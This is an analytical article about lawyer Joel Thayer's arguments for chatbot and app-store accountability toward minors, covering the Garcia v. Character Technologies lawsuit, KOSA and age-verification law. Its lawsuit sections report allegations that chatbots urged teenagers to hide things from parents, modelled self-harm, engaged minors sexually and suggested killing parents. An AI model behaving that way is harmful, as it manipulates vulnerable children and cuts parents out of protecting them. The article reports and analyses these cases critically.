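# Joel Thayer on AI chatbots, children's online safety and platform accountability

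## Who Joel Thayer is and the law behind the argument

Joel Thayer is an American technology and telecommunications lawyer who argues that companies should be accountable for the harm their apps and AI chatbots do to minors, and that the law leaves too much of the work of protecting children to parents. He is president of the Digital Progress Institute, a technology and telecoms policy think tank, and senior fellow for AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute, a larger think tank founded in 2021 by veterans of the first Trump administration. He signed a June 2026 column as senior fellow and a July 2026 article as institute president. His ProMarket contributor page, *Joel Thayer*, also lists a fellowship at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator.

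Earlier in his career, Thayer worked for two members of Congress, clerked for Ajit Pai at the Federal Communications Commission and for Maureen Ohlhausen at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and was policy counsel at ACT | The App Association, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Joel Thayer*. He then practised at the firm Phillips Lytle. He has since founded his own firm, Thayer PLLC, according to ITIF's *Joel Thayer*.

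Thayer's institute helped design one of the laws he most often defends, the App Store Accountability Act. A federal bill and several state laws share this name, and they make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Thayer discloses in a footnote to the law-review article *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products* (2025) that the institute helped design the Act's "legal and policy framework". In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 2 December 2025, Thayer (2025) said that some of the bills under discussion rested on "frameworks we helped develop", but he did not say which bills. He therefore has a stake in the Act's design when he predicts that it will survive in court.

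Thayer names no donors in either place. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* quotes a Bloomberg report that Meta helps to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that wrote model legislation for the Act. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in a law that puts age checks on Apple and Google. But the Alliance and the Digital Progress Institute are separate organisations. Both appear on a list of the Act's supporters from the Office of Rep. John James, its House sponsor, but that isn't evidence that they share funding.

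### From social media to chatbots

Thayer developed this argument in writing about social media. In May 2023, in *Parents to Big Tech*, Thayer and Frederick (2023) urged Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The bill, as then written, would have given platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors. Kara Frederick directed technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That November, Morell and Toscano (2023) thanked Thayer, among other reviewers, for comments on *Making Smartphones and App Stores Safe for Kids*, a brief about regulating devices and app stores. On 6 December 2023, Thayer and Frederick published a second article, "A Way to Protect Kids Online That Passes Constitutional Muster", which discussed age verification through the app stores.

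The title of that second article points to the problem Thayer has worked on since. States had begun passing laws that required social media sites to check ages, and judges were blocking those laws on free-speech grounds. Thayer's 2025 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* gives his fullest answer. He draws on a 2023 observation by one of those judges, Timothy Brooks of Arkansas, that iPhones and iPads already let parents choose their children's apps and limit their time on them. Thayer reasons that if the controls are on the device, the law can place the duty there too. That December, he argued for the Act, KOSA and an age-check bill for pornography sites before the House.

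Chatbots became central to Thayer's work in 2026. In April, Thayer (2026) proposed in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that chatbot companies require user accounts, verify ages, link each child's account to a parent's and publish safety data. In June, Thayer and Stacey Schieffelin presented many of these ideas to a general audience in their column *It's 10 PM, Do You Know Where Your Children Are?* Burtell and Thayer then described the parent-linked accounts and disclosures in more detail in *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, which the America First Policy Institute published on 9 July. A week later, Thayer addressed how much state law Congress should displace in return for such protections.

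Thayer's proposed remedies changed over these three years. Under a duty of care, a company is judged by what it does to prevent harm. Burtell and Thayer ask for less in their July 2026 paper. They stress that they do not tell AI companies how to build their products, only to inform parents and give them controls. These proposals add to the duty of care, which Thayer has not dropped. In the same month, he listed KOSA among the protections Congress should consider.

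### The argument in three steps

Thayer's argument starts from the claim that companies earn more the longer children stay on their products, and that they know what this does to the children. He told the House that child exploitation "pays well" and that Meta values each child at $270, though his footnote for that figure cites a Heritage Foundation post on X, not a Meta document. He added that children's data now also feeds AI programs. On chatbots, Burtell and Thayer rely on January 2026 court filings, which allege that Mark Zuckerberg personally rejected staff recommendations for guardrails on Meta's chatbots for minors. These allegations concern one company's choices, so they are weaker support for a claim about the whole industry.

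According to Thayer, parents lack both the information and the tools to respond. The July paper for the America First Policy Institute gives the example of a Texas teenager, J.F., whose parents had set Apple's controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, was rated 12+, so he could download it without their knowledge. Burtell and Thayer write that parents can either block AI altogether or allow it without being able to see what happens.

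Opponents contest this second step most directly, because parental controls do exist. Judges have cited them as a reason to strike down age-check laws, since if parents can already filter and limit, the state has a less restrictive option than a mandate. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Carding the Internet Still Isn't Constitutional* makes the same argument against app-store laws. Thayer's own position is slightly awkward, because his 2025 article relies on the strength of Apple's and Google's controls to show that the stores can do the job, but he testified that parents are left with "almost no resources". The July paper partly reconciles the two by saying that Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link work "as far as they go", but depend on accurate app ratings and on the child using an account the parent has linked.

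Thayer concludes from these premises that the law must put duties on companies. His favourite comparison is the corner shop. A state that wants to keep cigarettes from children makes the shop check identification and holds it liable if it does not, and nobody expects a manufacturer such as Philip Morris to check customers' ages. He also appeals to contract law. In a Washington Times article (2026) written with Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety group Heat Initiative, he argued that "trillion-dollar corporations" should not enter binding commercial relationships with minors, and that a child enters one by tapping "download". The cigarette comparison is loose, because a shop may not sell to a child even with a parent's consent, whereas the Act would permit any download that a parent approves. The Act would shift to the company the work of finding out that the customer is a child and involving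 the parent.

Thayer does not oppose AI, and his institute wants the United States to win what he called "the AI war" in his testimony. He also said that "we do not believe children should serve as its casualties". These two aims conflict over federal preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. Many lawmakers fear that fifty sets of state AI rules would slow American companies in competing with China. In *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, Thayer (2026) accepts that fear as legitimate and treats preemption as a bargain in which Congress may override more state law only if it provides more protection of its own.

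Thayer describes three versions of the bargain. Under a federal floor, Congress sets minimum rules and states may go further, which leaves the patchwork of state laws mostly intact. He places the child-safety package that the House had just passed largely in this group. Conflict preemption, the version he prefers, removes only state laws that directly interfere with a federal one. He would build it around KOSA and the Act. Field preemption would bar states from the subject almost entirely. In exchange, he would want both of those laws, age checks for pornography sites and a right for individuals to sue chatbot companies, which he calls "a tall order for Congress".

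### The legal terms

Two federal statutes from the 1990s already cover some of these issues. Section 230, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site. The law does not protect content that the company helped to create, so its application to chatbots is disputed, because the company's model writes the reply but does so in response to a user's prompt. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. Thayer quotes a concurring judge from that case against the industry's free-speech claims, although the case was decided on Section 230. The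 two defences are in tension, because a company that calls a chatbot's words its own protected speech will find it harder to argue that someone else supplied them.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children, and to general-audience services that have "actual knowledge" that a particular user is a child. The second condition gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages. A general-audience service can ban under-13s in its terms, accept whatever birth date a user types in, and have no obligations under COPPA to most of its young users as long as it does not know their ages. Thayer wants to close this gap through the Act, under which app stores would tell apps whether a user is a minor or an adult, and this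 "age signal" would count as actual knowledge. Another option is to change the knowledge standard itself. Brookings' *Congress should make children's privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law* discusses a package that would also cover companies that "should have known".

COPPA is a privacy law, and Thayer and Frederick complained in 2023 that even where it applies, it does nothing about harm to a child's mental or physical health once the child is online. They also thought its penalties were too small to matter. In 2019 the FTC fined Musical.ly, now TikTok, $5.7 million and Google and YouTube $170 million over children's data. Thayer and Frederick compared those fines with Google's annual revenue, which they then put at more than $180 billion.

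New duties must also comply with the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. When a law burdens protected speech, the outcome often depends on which test the court applies. A law that singles out speech for its subject or message is content-based and faces strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws pass. A content-neutral law, which applies regardless of what the speech is about, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden "substantially more speech than necessary".

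The choice of test can affect whether a law survives, as it did in *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025). The case concerned Arkansas's Social Media Safety Act of 2023, which required certain social media platforms to verify the age of every account holder in the state so that minors could not open accounts without parental consent. Judge Brooks found that the law singled out companies based on the content they carried and who was speaking, so he applied strict scrutiny and struck it down. Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge* quotes him as saying that the state "takes a hatchet" to protected speech where the Constitution demands a scalpel.

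Thayer concludes that legislators should write laws that cover every app or every chatbot, since a law that makes no distinctions by content should get the easier test, intermediate scrutiny. But a law that reaches harmless apps also burdens more speech, and intermediate scrutiny limits how much speech a law can burden. A broad law also may not get the easier test. A federal district court applied strict scrutiny to the Texas version of the Act and blocked it. The Fifth Circuit then let it take effect during the appeal, in an order reprinted in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026).

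Thayer relies on three recent Supreme Court decisions, none of which involved a chatbot. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. The majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that would bar TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

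*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025) is the closest of the three to Thayer's subject. The Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. Minors do have a right to receive most of what app stores carry and chatbots write, and the International Center for Law & Economics expects courts to keep rejecting age checks there. Thayer reads the decision more broadly, as allowing states to apply online the age limits they already enforce offline.

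## The chatbot lawsuits, company liability and the Kids Online Safety Act

Thayer wants companies to answer for harm to minors in court and under new statutory duties. His evidence about chatbots comes mainly from the cases of four teenagers whose families sued. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after ten months of talking to characters on Character.AI. Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died in November 2023 after about three months with a Character.AI chatbot called Hero, and her parents sued in Colorado in September 2025. Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. J.F., the Texas teenager, survived. His mother and the family of an 11-year-old girl, B.R., sued together in December 2024, when he was 17.

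### What the families allege

In their July 2026 paper for the America First Policy Institute, Burtell and Thayer sort the harms into alienation from parents, the normalising of self-harm and suicide, and sexual exploitation. The accounts under each category are allegations, and the families' lawyers chose which parts of the transcripts to quote.

Alienation from parents appears most clearly in the cases of Adam Raine and J.F. ChatGPT allegedly told Adam that it was "honestly wise" not to tell his mother about his suicidal thoughts. The characters J.F. talked to called his mother "way too protective", and when she forgot to buy him a pencil sharpener, one told him this fitted a pattern of neglect. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint, the app convinced him that limiting him to two hours' free time a day was child abuse and suggested that killing his parents might be a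 reasonable response.

J.F.'s case is also the best support for Thayer's claim that parents lack adequate tools. His parents had set Apple's age limit, banned social media and restricted his screen time, but he was still able to download Character.AI at 15 because the app was rated 12+. In *Testimony of A.F*, his mother, A.F. (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that the results included panic attacks, weight loss and self-harm, and that the family searched for a cause before finding the conversations on his phone.

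One Character.AI bot allegedly told J.F. that it used to harm itself when it was sad. According to the complaint, he had never harmed himself before using the app and began within weeks. When he planned to show his parents his injuries, another bot told him his parents did not sound like people who would care. Hero suggested that Juliana Peralta talk to people in her life, but also urged her to keep returning to the app and did not direct her to help when she said she was going to write a suicide letter. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI's moderation system flagged more than 300 of his messages as self-harm content, yet according to the complaint it never stopped a conversation. This is the most damaging of the allegations because the company's own software had already detected the danger.

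The sexual allegations centre on Sewell Setzer and B.R. One character posed as a schoolteacher and made sexual advances to Sewell. Another, modelled on a *Game of Thrones* queen, called him "child" during sexual role-play. B.R. first saw the app at nine and used it for almost two years before her mother found out. Burtell and Thayer add that Meta called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" in its internal guidelines, and removed the line only after journalists asked about it. A written guideline is harder to excuse as a malfunction than a stray reply, but none of the four families sued Meta.

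Thayer sometimes puts the allegations too strongly. He and Schieffelin wrote in June 2026 that the four teenagers "were each encouraged to mutilate themselves or commit suicide". In the July paper's account, Hero kept Juliana Peralta attached to the app and failed to get her help, which is a different accusation. Sewell Setzer's last exchange is ambiguous. He asked a character what it would say if he could "come home right now", and it told him to do so. His mother treats the reply as encouragement to die, but a jury would have had to decide what the exchange meant and whether it caused his death.

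### How much the cases can show

Lawsuits can show that a product failed badly, and sometimes that its maker had warning, but not how often it fails. Only families who found the transcripts and a lawyer sue, and nobody has counted the comparable conversations that ended safely. A complaint also cannot settle whether the chatbot made a child suicidal or the child was already in danger before turning to it.

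Burtell and Thayer acknowledge a version of this objection. They write that defenders of the present rules argue that some children among millions of users will inevitably discuss suicide and act on it, and that a search engine or library could expose them to the same material. They answer that the transcripts show chatbots taking an active part. This is a good reply to the comparison with a library, since a library book does not discourage a particular child from talking to his mother, but it does not answer the argument that some such cases are inevitable among millions of users.

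For wider evidence, Burtell and Thayer cite the Heat Initiative, which spent 50 hours testing Character.AI through child accounts and found bots routinely telling children to keep their AI relationships secret from their parents. They call the testing independent, which is true with respect to Character.AI, but the Heat Initiative is an advocacy group run by Gardner, Thayer's co-author. The tests make it harder to dismiss J.F.'s transcripts as a freak result. However, they can't show how often this happens to real children, because the testers decided what to say and how long to continue.

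Thayer's other number comes from the Pew Research Center, which found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Thayer's April 2026 paper changes "teenagers" to "children", and the June column goes further, saying that 64% of children "already use AI regularly". Pew's figure for daily use is much lower, at nearly a third of teenagers, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*. Pew measured use, not harm, but so many teenagers use chatbots that even a rare failure could reach many of them.

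### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, a lawyer and the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before they left to start the company. Google rehired them in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed the company's model. Google told Michigan Public (2024) that it was a separate company from Character.AI.

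Garcia's lawyers set out her claims in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. They include wrongful death, negligence, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, breaches of Florida's consumer-protection law and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Thayer's April account mentions wrongful death, negligence and unfair practices but leaves out product liability, although the ruling on that claim matters most for later design cases.

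The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, but she let most of it proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In ruling on such a request, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

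Conway first accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as earlier courts had let a beer seller assert the rights of its customers. She then considered whether the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared it to dialogue in video games and posts on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway said they had not explained how it resembled those things in the ways that mattered. She drew on *Moody*, where Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked in a separate opinion whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform hands decisions to an AI system. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the defendants free to try again with more evidence. Tech Justice Law says she found that chatbot outputs lacked the human intent that speech requires, but this goes further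 than her order.

Conway separated the app's design from its content when she ruled on the product liability claims. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so she allowed these claims only where they arose from defects in the app. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which was enough to plead a duty of care under Florida negligence law. She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies, and dismissed only the claim for emotional distress.

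Conway's order never mentions Section 230, and Law360's *Character.AI Defendants* (2025) reports that the motions relied on free speech, product liability law and jurisdiction. Confusion about this comes from secondary accounts such as ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, which introduces the statute and says that Garcia argues it does not apply. Garcia may well have held that view, but Conway did not have to decide the point, so the case offers no guidance on whether a chatbot company can use Section 230 as a defence.

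The free-speech group FIRE calls the speech ruling's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question is whose speech they are. He suggests that the defendants avoided that question by relying on listeners' rights, so they did not have to say whether they were publishers. He also calls the line between app defects and ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

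Goldman is persuasive about the chatbots' human mannerisms. A character stutters or insists it is a real person through its words, so a court that penalised this design would be penalising the words. His objection is weaker for claims about a missing report button or age check, which a company could add without changing the chatbot's replies. Goldman argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the Constitution forbids the government to require one. The Supreme Court weakened that premise a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld age checks for pornography sites in *Paxton*.

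On 7 January 2026, the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed to settle. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) describes a settlement "in principle" that still had to be finalised and approved by the court. The companies also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. The settlement left no appellate precedent, and no jury weighed the evidence on causation. Garcia's lawyers had told the court that a message Sewell sent minutes before his death was their most significant evidence so far, but its text is blacked out in the public filing. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia said that the company called his last messages trade secrets and that she had not been allowed to read them.

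Thayer gets two facts about the case wrong in his April paper. He dates Sewell's death to 25 February 2025, four months after Sewell's mother sued. Sewell died on 28 February 2024, the date given in the June column. Conway's order may have contributed to the mistake, since it misprints the year of Sewell's last messages as 2025. Thayer also writes that Conway allowed the case "to continue to trial", although the parties had announced their settlement three months before the paper. The second error affects his argument more. He presents *Garcia* as a sign that lower courts are starting to apply Barrett's reasoning to AI, but it is one trial judge's provisional ruling, which no other court has to follow.

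### Liability after harm

Conway's distinction between design and content matters well beyond Florida. Plaintiffs have a better chance of reaching a jury if they challenge a chatbot's design rather than its words, because a claim about its words invites a free-speech defence, and perhaps one under Section 230.

Thayer's preferred authority on company responsibility is *Anderson v. TikTok*, the case of the ten-year-old girl and the "challenge" video. Thayer (2025), in *Testimony of Joel Thayer*, quotes the concurring judge, Paul Matey, who complained of a digital world with "no oversight, no accountability, no remedy". Matey objected to a broad reading of Section 230. He thought the statute protects a company when it merely hosts other people's material, but not when it decides to promote material it knows to be dangerous. His reasoning is more useful to someone suing over a recommendation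 algorithm than to someone suing a chatbot company that claims First Amendment protection. Because Matey wrote separately, his opinion does not bind other courts.

Juries have since accepted claims of this kind against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. That month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's consumer-protection case. The companies said they would appeal. Jury verdicts don't set precedent, so higher courts could still reject the legal theory behind both results. The theory is also harder to apply to chatbots, because much of a chatbot's design is how it talks, whereas a social media company can remove endless scrolling without changing any posts.

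The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that strict liability, which doesn't require fault, could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. He reasons that courts see the visible injury but not the diffuse benefits. His argument is weaker against a negligence claim like Adam Raine's, which would depend on whether OpenAI responded reasonably to messages it had already flagged.

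Arbitration terms can also keep a family out of court. J.F.'s mother testified that Character.AI forced her into private arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Those terms capped the company's liability at $100, and she says the company refused to take part once she began the arbitration. Her account illustrates Thayer's complaint about binding contracts with minors better than any example he gives.

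In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Any of them could take the question Conway left open to an appeals court. Lawsuits come after an injury, and Thayer also wants Congress to impose duties that apply before anyone is hurt.

### Duties before harm

The Senate version of KOSA would require platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms to minors, including suicidal behaviour, eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. Platforms would also have to give minors protective settings by default, let them turn off personalised recommendations and offer tools to parents. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty of care, and families would gain no new right to sue. The Senate passed a bill with this approach by 91 votes to 3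 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it, and its sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025.

The text before the House subcommittee in December 2025 was considerably weaker. It dropped the duty of care and would have required platforms to keep "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, which left out suicide and eating disorders. It would also have overridden state laws that relate to its provisions, while the Senate version lets states give minors stronger protection. That difference matters to families because Garcia sued under Florida law and had asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer-protection rules.

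Thayer endorsed the House text. He mentions KOSA in only one sentence of his testimony, listing it among "the bills before us today," which he says are "poised to resolve many of the challenges" parents face. He does not mention the missing duty of care, although he and Frederick had urged Congress in 2023 to pass a version that contained one. The House text also displaced more state law than the conflict preemption he came to prefer in July 2026. His support for KOSA is long-standing, but his testimony does not show which version he thinks Congress should pass. The choice matters to his argument because three of his four cases ended in suicide.

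The main objection to KOSA is that it would lead to censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argue that a platform cannot know which post will worsen a teenager's depression or eating disorder. They say platforms would avoid liability by removing or hiding whole subjects, including material that helps young people recover, and that officials enforcing the law could press platforms to suppress views the officials dislike. Supporters reply that the duty covers design features rather than individual posts, that minors could still search for whatever they wanted, and that the Senate text forbids enforcement based on users' viewpoints. These limits protect against direct government censorship better than against over-caution by platforms, because a recommendation system is a design feature and the simplest way to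 make one safer is to stop it recommending sensitive subjects. The House text reduces this risk by dropping the broad duty, but that also removes much of the protection for minors.

KOSA also fits chatbots poorly. The Senate bill covers video games, messaging apps, streaming services and online platforms, and it defines an online platform as a service that mainly provides a community forum for material from users. Character.AI might qualify, because its users create and share characters. A private conversation with ChatGPT, such as Adam Raine's, looks much less like a forum. J.F.'s mother asked senators for legislation that "extends not only to social media applications" but also to generative AI. The House passed a broader child-safety package in July 2026, but in December KOSA was still a bill.

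## How the App Store Accountability Act would check ages

The App Store Accountability Act would apply when a child tries to download an app, and would make Apple and Google do most of the work. KOSA would govern how platforms treat children who already use them.

### From the age check to the signal

The U.S. Senate's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), which Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced in May as S. 1586, would cover app stores with more than five million users in the United States. When someone opens an account, the store would have to ask their age and verify it by a commercially available method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". It would then put the user in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The FTC would publish nonbinding guidance on compliance.

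A minor's account must be linked to a parent's, and the store must get the parent's consent before each download, purchase or in-app purchase. The request must describe what personal data the app collects and shares and how the developer protects it. It must also include the app's age rating and content description, if it has them. If the developer makes a significant change, such as adding advertisements or collecting a new kind of data, the store must ask the parent again.

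The store sends the app the user's age band and whether a parent has consented. This signal gives the developer actual knowledge of the age band. Developers may use the information to enforce their own age limits, comply with other laws and set features or defaults. They may not share it with outside companies other than their service providers. They also may not enforce their terms of service against a minor without a parent's consent.

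The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the Act, and families would get no new right to sue. Developers would have a safe harbour if they rely on the store's data in good faith, meet their other duties and follow accepted standards for ratings. The safe harbour would protect them only from claims under the Act.

Thayer's 2025 law-review article describes a slightly different law from the Senate text. It calls the age signal a digital "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", says apps must display age ratings and extends the safe harbour to app stores. The Senate text has four age bands, leaves ratings voluntary and protects only developers. Voluntary ratings make the bill easier to defend in court but may give parents less information.

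### A 15-year-old tries to download a chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old in J.F.'s position gets a new phone and wants a chatbot app with a 12+ rating. The store checks his age when he opens an account, puts him in the 13-to-15 band and links him to his mother's account. When he taps "download", the store sends his mother a consent request. The app installs only if she agrees, and its developer then learns that he is between 13 and 15 and has a parent's consent.

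That would have made a difference to J.F.'s parents, who did not know he had downloaded Character.AI. *Amicus Curiae Brief of Bipartisan Technology Scholars* (Jones and Thayer, 2025) cites Common Sense Media's finding that three in four teenagers have used AI companions, while only 37% of parents know about it. With a compulsory request, many of the parents who don't know would learn which app their child wanted.

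The mother in this example would see a list of data practices and the same 12+ rating that let the app through in J.F.'s case, but not what the chatbot might say. The app would not have to treat her son differently. Its developer would know that he was 15, but this would trigger no duty under COPPA, which protects only children under 13. Her consent could help the company, because it would lift the Act's ban on enforcing the terms of service against him. Those terms might include an arbitration clause like the one Character.AI used against J.F.'s mother, although he would keep a minor's ordinary right to cancel a contract.

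The boy could also avoid the store by using Character.AI or ChatGPT in the web browser that comes with the phone. The Act's consent rule covers only downloads and purchases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), Utah and Louisiana now require consent the first time a minor opens many pre-loaded apps. But a parent who approves a browser in effect approves every chatbot the child can reach through it.

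Other parents may approve requests out of habit. A teenager might need permission for a school app, several games and each purchase inside them, and again whenever an app changes significantly. Thayer's article gives no evidence on how carefully parents would read these requests.

The bill has two further gaps. Stores need to check ages only when someone creates an account, so a child who already has one could avoid the check. Stores must also verify that the linked "parent" is an adult, but the bill does not expressly require them to confirm the relationship, so an 18-year-old friend might be accepted as the parent.

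### Why the app stores

Thayer chooses the app stores because of their control over phones. He quotes Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, calling them "the single choking point" of the mobile ecosystem. Two companies are easier to supervise than thousands of developers, but Thayer overstates the stores' reach when he writes that every service passes through one of them, since chatbots are also available on the web.

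He also argues that Apple and Google already have the information they need. Both collect birth dates. Apple requires an adult to provide a credit card or government ID when creating an account for a child under 13, and Google accepts the same kinds of proof when it verifies a user's age. Both companies can therefore check ages, but they may not have checked everyone's, and a birth date typed in during set-up is no more reliable than one typed into a social media app.

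Thayer's weakest example is App Tracking Transparency, which he describes as a way Apple has already pushed age verification and consent through its store. The feature makes apps ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites, but it doesn't establish the user's age. It does show that Apple can impose a consent screen on every developer, which is part of what the Act requires.

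Thayer also infers too much from the FTC's 2014 settlements with Apple and Google. The settlements require the companies to get "express, informed consent" before charging customers for in-app purchases, and he reasons that they must "theoretically" have age checks to comply. But a store can ask all account holders to approve charges without knowing their ages.

Thayer's argument is stronger when he compares one check at the store with a separate check in every app. The store would hold the proof of age, and the app would receive only an age signal. Apple's and Google's digital wallets can already confirm a fact about a user without sharing the whole identity document. The Senate bill also limits the data stores may collect for age checks to what is "strictly necessary" and requires them to protect it.

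Most adults now download apps without proving their age. The Reason Foundation's *The App Store Accountability Act would undermine privacy and parental choice* warns that the Act would require stores to collect government IDs or biometric scans from potentially hundreds of millions of people. Thayer replies that facial scans are unnecessary and that the stores already hold the data. But a check based on unverified birth dates would be easy to fool, and better proof would require stores to collect more data. The age signal would also reduce privacy, because even the developer of a torch app would learn that a user is a child.

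Checking ages in app stores also affects which companies pay for the checks. Meta, X and Snap publicly backed Utah's law in 2025. Apple and Google are members of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which sued to stop the Texas version. A store-level check would spare social media companies the expense of verifying ages and much of the blame for errors. A signal that a user is under 13 would still trigger those companies' duties under COPPA.

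Thayer defends this division of labour with his corner-shop comparison, which fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot company processes every message and can change how its product responds to a minor, whereas a cigarette company has no contact with the smoker after the sale and cannot alter a cigarette for a 15-year-old. Yet the Act would give chatbot companies few duties after the download.

### The First Amendment argument

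Thayer's constitutional argument builds on his objection to contracts with minors. He treats a law about minors' downloads as regulating contracts rather than speech. The America First Policy Institute's model bill, the *App Store Accountability Act*, also rests on the claim that large companies "cannot enter into sophisticated contracts with minors".

Strictly speaking, minors can make contracts. In his Supreme Court brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Tech Scholars in Support of Respondents*, Thayer (2026) explains that the common law lets a minor cancel a contract but does not make it void from the start. He also notes that Texas gives parents a say over minors' bank accounts and life insurance. His most useful example is tattooing, which some courts treat as protected expression, although every state either requires a parent's consent or bans it for minors.

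The contract argument would also justify requiring a parent's consent for every book a teenager bought, since buying a book is a contract too. Few people would accept such a law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, even though each sale was a commercial transaction.

In his brief, Thayer reads the Texas law narrowly to reduce the burden on speech. He argues that it "does not bar a minor from downloading" anything, and that the relevant violation is enforcing a contract against a minor without a parent's consent. On this reading, a store could give a chatbot to a 15-year-old without asking his parents, as long as nobody enforced the terms against him. That would make the law easier to defend but much less useful, and the comparison with a shop would no longer hold, because a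 shop is liable for the sale itself. This reading does not fit the Senate bill, which requires consent before the download and makes any violation enforceable.

Thayer argues that the Act is content-neutral because it covers every app, applying equally to a Bible app and to TikTok. He contrasts it with the Ohio law in *NetChoice v. Yost* (2024), which required parental consent for children under 16 to use websites that targeted children or that children were likely to use. Ohio also said it was regulating contracts. The court disagreed, partly because a child needed a parent's consent to accept Facebook's terms but not the *New York Times*'s.

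Age ratings raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Thayer relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which gives states more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service. But whether a chatbot is suitable for a 13-year-old is a matter of judgement. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to a Texas law that made booksellers rate books for sexual content. Thayer's article does not discuss that case, which is a problem for his defence of the Texas Act, where ratings are compulsory, but matters less for the Senate bill.

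### The Texas case

Judge Robert Pitman rejected most of this reasoning when he blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, in an order included in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur*. He compared the law to one that made every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter or buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny because he found the law content-based, since it exempted emergency services and certain college-entrance tests, and Texas wanted to shield minors from material it considered harmful.

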